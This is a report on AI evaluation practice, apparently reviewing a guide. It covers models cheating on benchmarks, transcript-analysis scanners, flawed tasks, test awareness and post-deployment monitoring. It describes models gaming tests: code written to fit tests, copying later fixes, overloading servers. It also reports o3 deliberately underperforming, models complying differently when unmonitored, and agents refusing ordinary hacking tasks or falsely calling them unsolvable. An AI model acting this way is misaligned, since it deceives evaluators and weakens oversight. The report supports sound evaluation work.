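| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a later version of the software, in which someone had already fixed the fault | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check, or wrote code that worked only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting a known flaw) | Overloaded the server instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

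The cheating was unevenly spread across models, which these averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, US CAISI had run five models on 498 tasks each. All five cases of code written to fit the tests came from one model, o4-mini, so its score was about 1 point too high. Both cases of looking up later code came from another, o3, which gained about 0.4 points. The search found no successful cheating by the other three. A 1-point gain is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models, and it puts a model that sticks to the intended task at a disadvantage. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks.

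The figures are minimums because the search may have missed cases. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grader restores the tests before marking. A stronger model might succeed where these failed, and NIST expects cheating may become a larger threat as models improve.

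US CAISI's *Background* to the study mentions much larger effects elsewhere. When the evaluator Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often. These rates probably overstate cheating on ordinary tasks, which a model can pass honestly.

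Evaluators can close many of the loopholes once they know about them. According to US CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency now runs coding tests offline, while agents in hacking tests may install software and visit approved sites. The agency also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench prompt barred models from looking up further information about a flaw, although a human expert would normally download the program's source code. The new prompt allows this and states that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. The evaluator then has to enforce the rule, because a model otherwise gains by ignoring it.

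*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, reports that the benchmark's developers made two major fixes, which prevented agents from cheating and lowered their success rates. But such fixes can make a test less realistic. For example, programmers have internet access at work, so an agent tested offline may do worse than it would in a real job.

### Transcript analysis in seven steps

Evaluators have to look at what the models did to find loopholes. The Network refers them to a method by researchers from UK AISI, US CAISI, METR and other organisations. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a Cybench test on which performance was unexpectedly low. The test had 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each.

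1. **Define the purpose.** They wanted to know whether a fault had made the results invalid. They also recorded the set-up, including the tools, the token limit and the fact that nobody had told the agents it was a test.
2. **Prepare a database.** They removed incomplete runs and put the rest into one format.
3. **Explore the transcripts.** Some low-scoring agents had called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those in other wording.
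4. **Refine the question.** "Is this test sound?" became a question about whether refusals caused the failures, with a list of signs to look for.
5. **Build a scanner.** A language model read each whole transcript and assigned it to one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They read whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later. Early versions sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified the prompt.
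6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared it with human labels on 400 samples, and it chose the right category 99% of the time. The review also revealed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so the researchers added this to the definition of an indirect refusal.
7. **Use the results.** An evaluator can rerun the tasks that the model refused, or test statistically whether refusals predict failure.

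This method is better than the guide on the third step. The Network particularly recommends reading failed runs and anomalous outputs, which is a good way to find refusals and broken tools. But all the cheating in US CAISI's table occurred in runs that the grader had marked as successes. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling successful runs as well as failed ones, including successes that took suspiciously few steps.

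Their validation is less convincing. After changing the definition, they ran the scanner on the same validation set. Reusing the set has the same weakness as tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, so one researcher could label them. For more subjective labels, such as whether an answer is harmful, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters.

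### Why scanners need human labels

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating. A scanner that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 27 real cases and about 100 false ones. Nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong, even though it would classify about 99% of the transcripts correctly.

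An evaluator who published the scanner's count would report more than four times as much cheating as there was. If she read the 127 flagged transcripts before publishing, she could discard the false alarms, but she would still miss three real cases. A random check of 100 unflagged transcripts would have only about a 3% chance of including one of them. A better way to find them is to start with a scanner that flags too much, such as every use of the internet, and narrow down the results by hand.

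US CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several reviewer models graded each transcript using a rubric, the original score and the intended solution. Each reviewer gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the agency counted cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every reported success. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, because Cybench hides its secret strings in so many ways that legitimate solutions can look suspicious.

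Labelling 400 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 33 hours, and agents' transcripts can take far longer than five minutes to read. Newer tools may help. *Transect* (2026), for example, describes software that turns a long transcript into a report with links to the original passages. Dubois and colleagues list the number of human labels needed as one of the field's open questions.

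The computing needed for review is easier to justify. An agent typically rereads its earlier work at every step. If it takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it processes about 5 million tokens, but the finished transcript has only 100,000. Three reviewers could each read the transcript once and together process about 6% as many tokens as the agent did.

The Network concedes that reading transcripts is most relevant for agents, which the guide does not cover. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point. An evaluator with a multiple-choice benchmark can therefore reasonably read a small sample of transcripts and spend the rest of her time on other work.

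### What scores had hidden

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied transcript analysis to the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They used runs from 13 models and asked LLM judges whether each answer should have counted as correct, then checked the tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy given to the agent. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading.

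The researchers measured how often an agent solved a task in all five attempts. The average was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. These averages imply a rate of under 2% on the faulty tasks, so researchers could learn almost nothing about the agents from that half of the benchmark.

Kirgis and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. They began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks always raises the average. Some of the removed tasks may have been hard as well as faulty, so agents might not reach 40% on corrected versions. The manual checks make it unlikely that the researchers simply discarded difficult questions, but finding the true score would require rerunning the agents on the repaired tasks.

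Models with similar scores also differed in important ways. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a company choosing between the two models would want to know about the difference, because real customers will also push for things the policy doesn't allow.

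Other evaluations had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and a finding that the people who maintain the software would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that better benchmarks would, in theory, make transcript analysis unnecessary, but they doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut in a long task. Their doubt fits the evidence, since evaluators discovered many of the known loopholes only after models had used them.

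Another objection is that any success should count, however the model achieved it, but that depends on what the test is meant to measure. The objection has some force in hacking tests, since a criminal would be just as happy to crash a server by overloading it. But an evaluator learns nothing from such a crash about whether the model can exploit software flaws. Similarly, an agent that copies an existing repair has not shown that it could fix a new fault. The evaluator can only decide whether a shortcut counts if she knows that the model took one.

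### When a model recognises a test

A transcript is less helpful when the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Small clues can reveal that a task is a test. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, error messages showed a folder name that identified the task as a benchmark. Dubois and colleagues report that researchers noticed this only later.

Awareness of being tested can distort a model's score in either direction. The model may act more carefully than it would with real users and so look safer, or it may hide an ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer wrongly on purpose. In another case, the model considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so a grader that saw only the final answer would have recorded an ordinary success.

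Lu Wang of the University of Michigan presented a newer measurement at a workshop that the research organisation FAR.AI held in Seoul on 6 July 2026, separately from the Network's meeting. Her method gives a model an instruction that conflicts with its values, and compares how often it complies when it believes someone is monitoring it and when it believes nobody is. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that the gap was wide across different models and grew as the stated chance of monitoring rose, but it gives no figures. The experiment measured responses to beliefs about monitoring, so it does not show how often models recognise an ordinary benchmark without being told.

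A model can recognise a test without saying so, because a clue can influence its answer without appearing in the text it writes. If a scanner finds remarks such as "this looks like a test" in 2% of transcripts, that figure is a minimum, and the share in which the model recognised the test could be far higher. A model that writes out more of its reasoning may also make more such remarks than an equally aware model that writes out less. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do.

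The Network acknowledges that a model may be aware it is being tested without saying so, and calls measuring this unspoken awareness an open line of research. Its advice to report when a model says it is being tested is worth following, but a report that records no such remarks could give readers false confidence. Evaluators should at least add that they could not test for unspoken awareness.

Evaluators can also check whether signs of a test change an agent's behavior. The broadband company's evaluator might run 200 refund cases with obviously invented customers, such as "Test User 1", and the same 200 with realistic names and account histories. If the agent skips the identity check in 4 of the first set and 16 of the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and she should rely on the realistic set. If there is no difference, the clues may not have affected the agent, or the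 realistic set may still contain others that she forgot to remove.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

A score can also mislead when the model neither cheats nor recognises the test, because an average hides occasional failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in families of four closely related versions.

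The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across a family of questions, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Each of the five got at least one answer right in every family. Across all 18 models, the gap between the score for getting at least one answer right and the score for consistent success ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 points for the least reliable.

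Much of the drop is to be expected. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts succeeds on all four about 89% of the time. If its errors had all fallen in the same few families, its strict score would have stayed near 97%, so the failures were apparently scattered across many families.

If 10,000 customers each asked a model with that 85.8% rate four easy questions, about 1,400 would get at least one wrong answer. The real figure for a broadband company would probably be lower. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that it would be surprising for a model to get wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for questions about fees. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions, so a larger token budget would not remove most of the errors.

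The guide allows for this kind of measurement, since it suggests repeated trials and, for risk assessment, worst-case statistics. But it is mainly for people measuring capability, and someone who follows it could report only a mean of 97%. For a model that will answer customers on its own, the report should also include the share of questions the model gets right in every trial. Evaluators who already run several trials can calculate this without running more. Testing close variants of each question takes more work, because someone has to write them.

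### Better tests and monitoring in use

Speakers at the FAR.AI workshop doubted many current tests. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that reliability is hard to measure because serious failures are rare. Changyi Li of Fudan University described agents that looked safe under normal conditions but failed under more pressure. Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio AI said the latest models match or beat human experts on many biology benchmarks, so the experts' answer keys can no longer measure further progress. These reports come from FAR.AI's own account of talks it chose to host, so they are better evidence of what worries researchers than of how common the faults are.

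Several speakers also offered fixes. SecureBio now asks models to predict the results of real but unpublished experiments, which no model can have seen. PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train other models, uses a judge to look for cheating and gives a flagged run only the score of the original, untrained model. Together with the repairs to CVE-Bench, these changes support the view that careful practice can fix testing, since evaluators can usually do something about a fault they can identify.

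Rare failures are harder to detect, because even a well-designed test may be too small. If a chatbot makes a serious error once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A company with a million conversations a year would have about ten such errors. Customers will also ask things that no tester thought of.

For these reasons, some member institutes already do more than test models before release. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of the South Korean institute, said at the workshop that one-time testing is no longer considered enough. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three parts of oversight: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. UK AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

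Monitoring has serious limits too. It detects an error only after it has happened, which is tolerable when a model gets a fee wrong but not when it helps someone with a biological weapon. Nobody can monitor every copy of a model that people have downloaded. Monitoring also means reading customers' conversations. Automated monitors raise false alarms and miss problems for the same reasons as transcript scanners, and those that depend on a model's visible reasoning will get weaker as that reasoning becomes less informative.

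Testing before release is essential where a single failure could be catastrophic, and it is often enough for comparing what models can do. But evaluators also need evidence from actual use to confirm that test results have external validity, meaning that they hold for a product's behavior with real users. The Network could tell evaluators to state which of their conclusions depend on monitoring after release, even if it leaves the details to another document.

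The broadband company could do this at little expense. Suppose its evaluator finds invented fees in 1% of test replies before launch. Each month after launch, staff mark 1,000 randomly chosen real replies with the same rubric. If they find about 10 replies with invented fees, the test was a good guide. If they find 40, something differs between the test and real use, and staff can start looking for the cause in those 40 transcripts.
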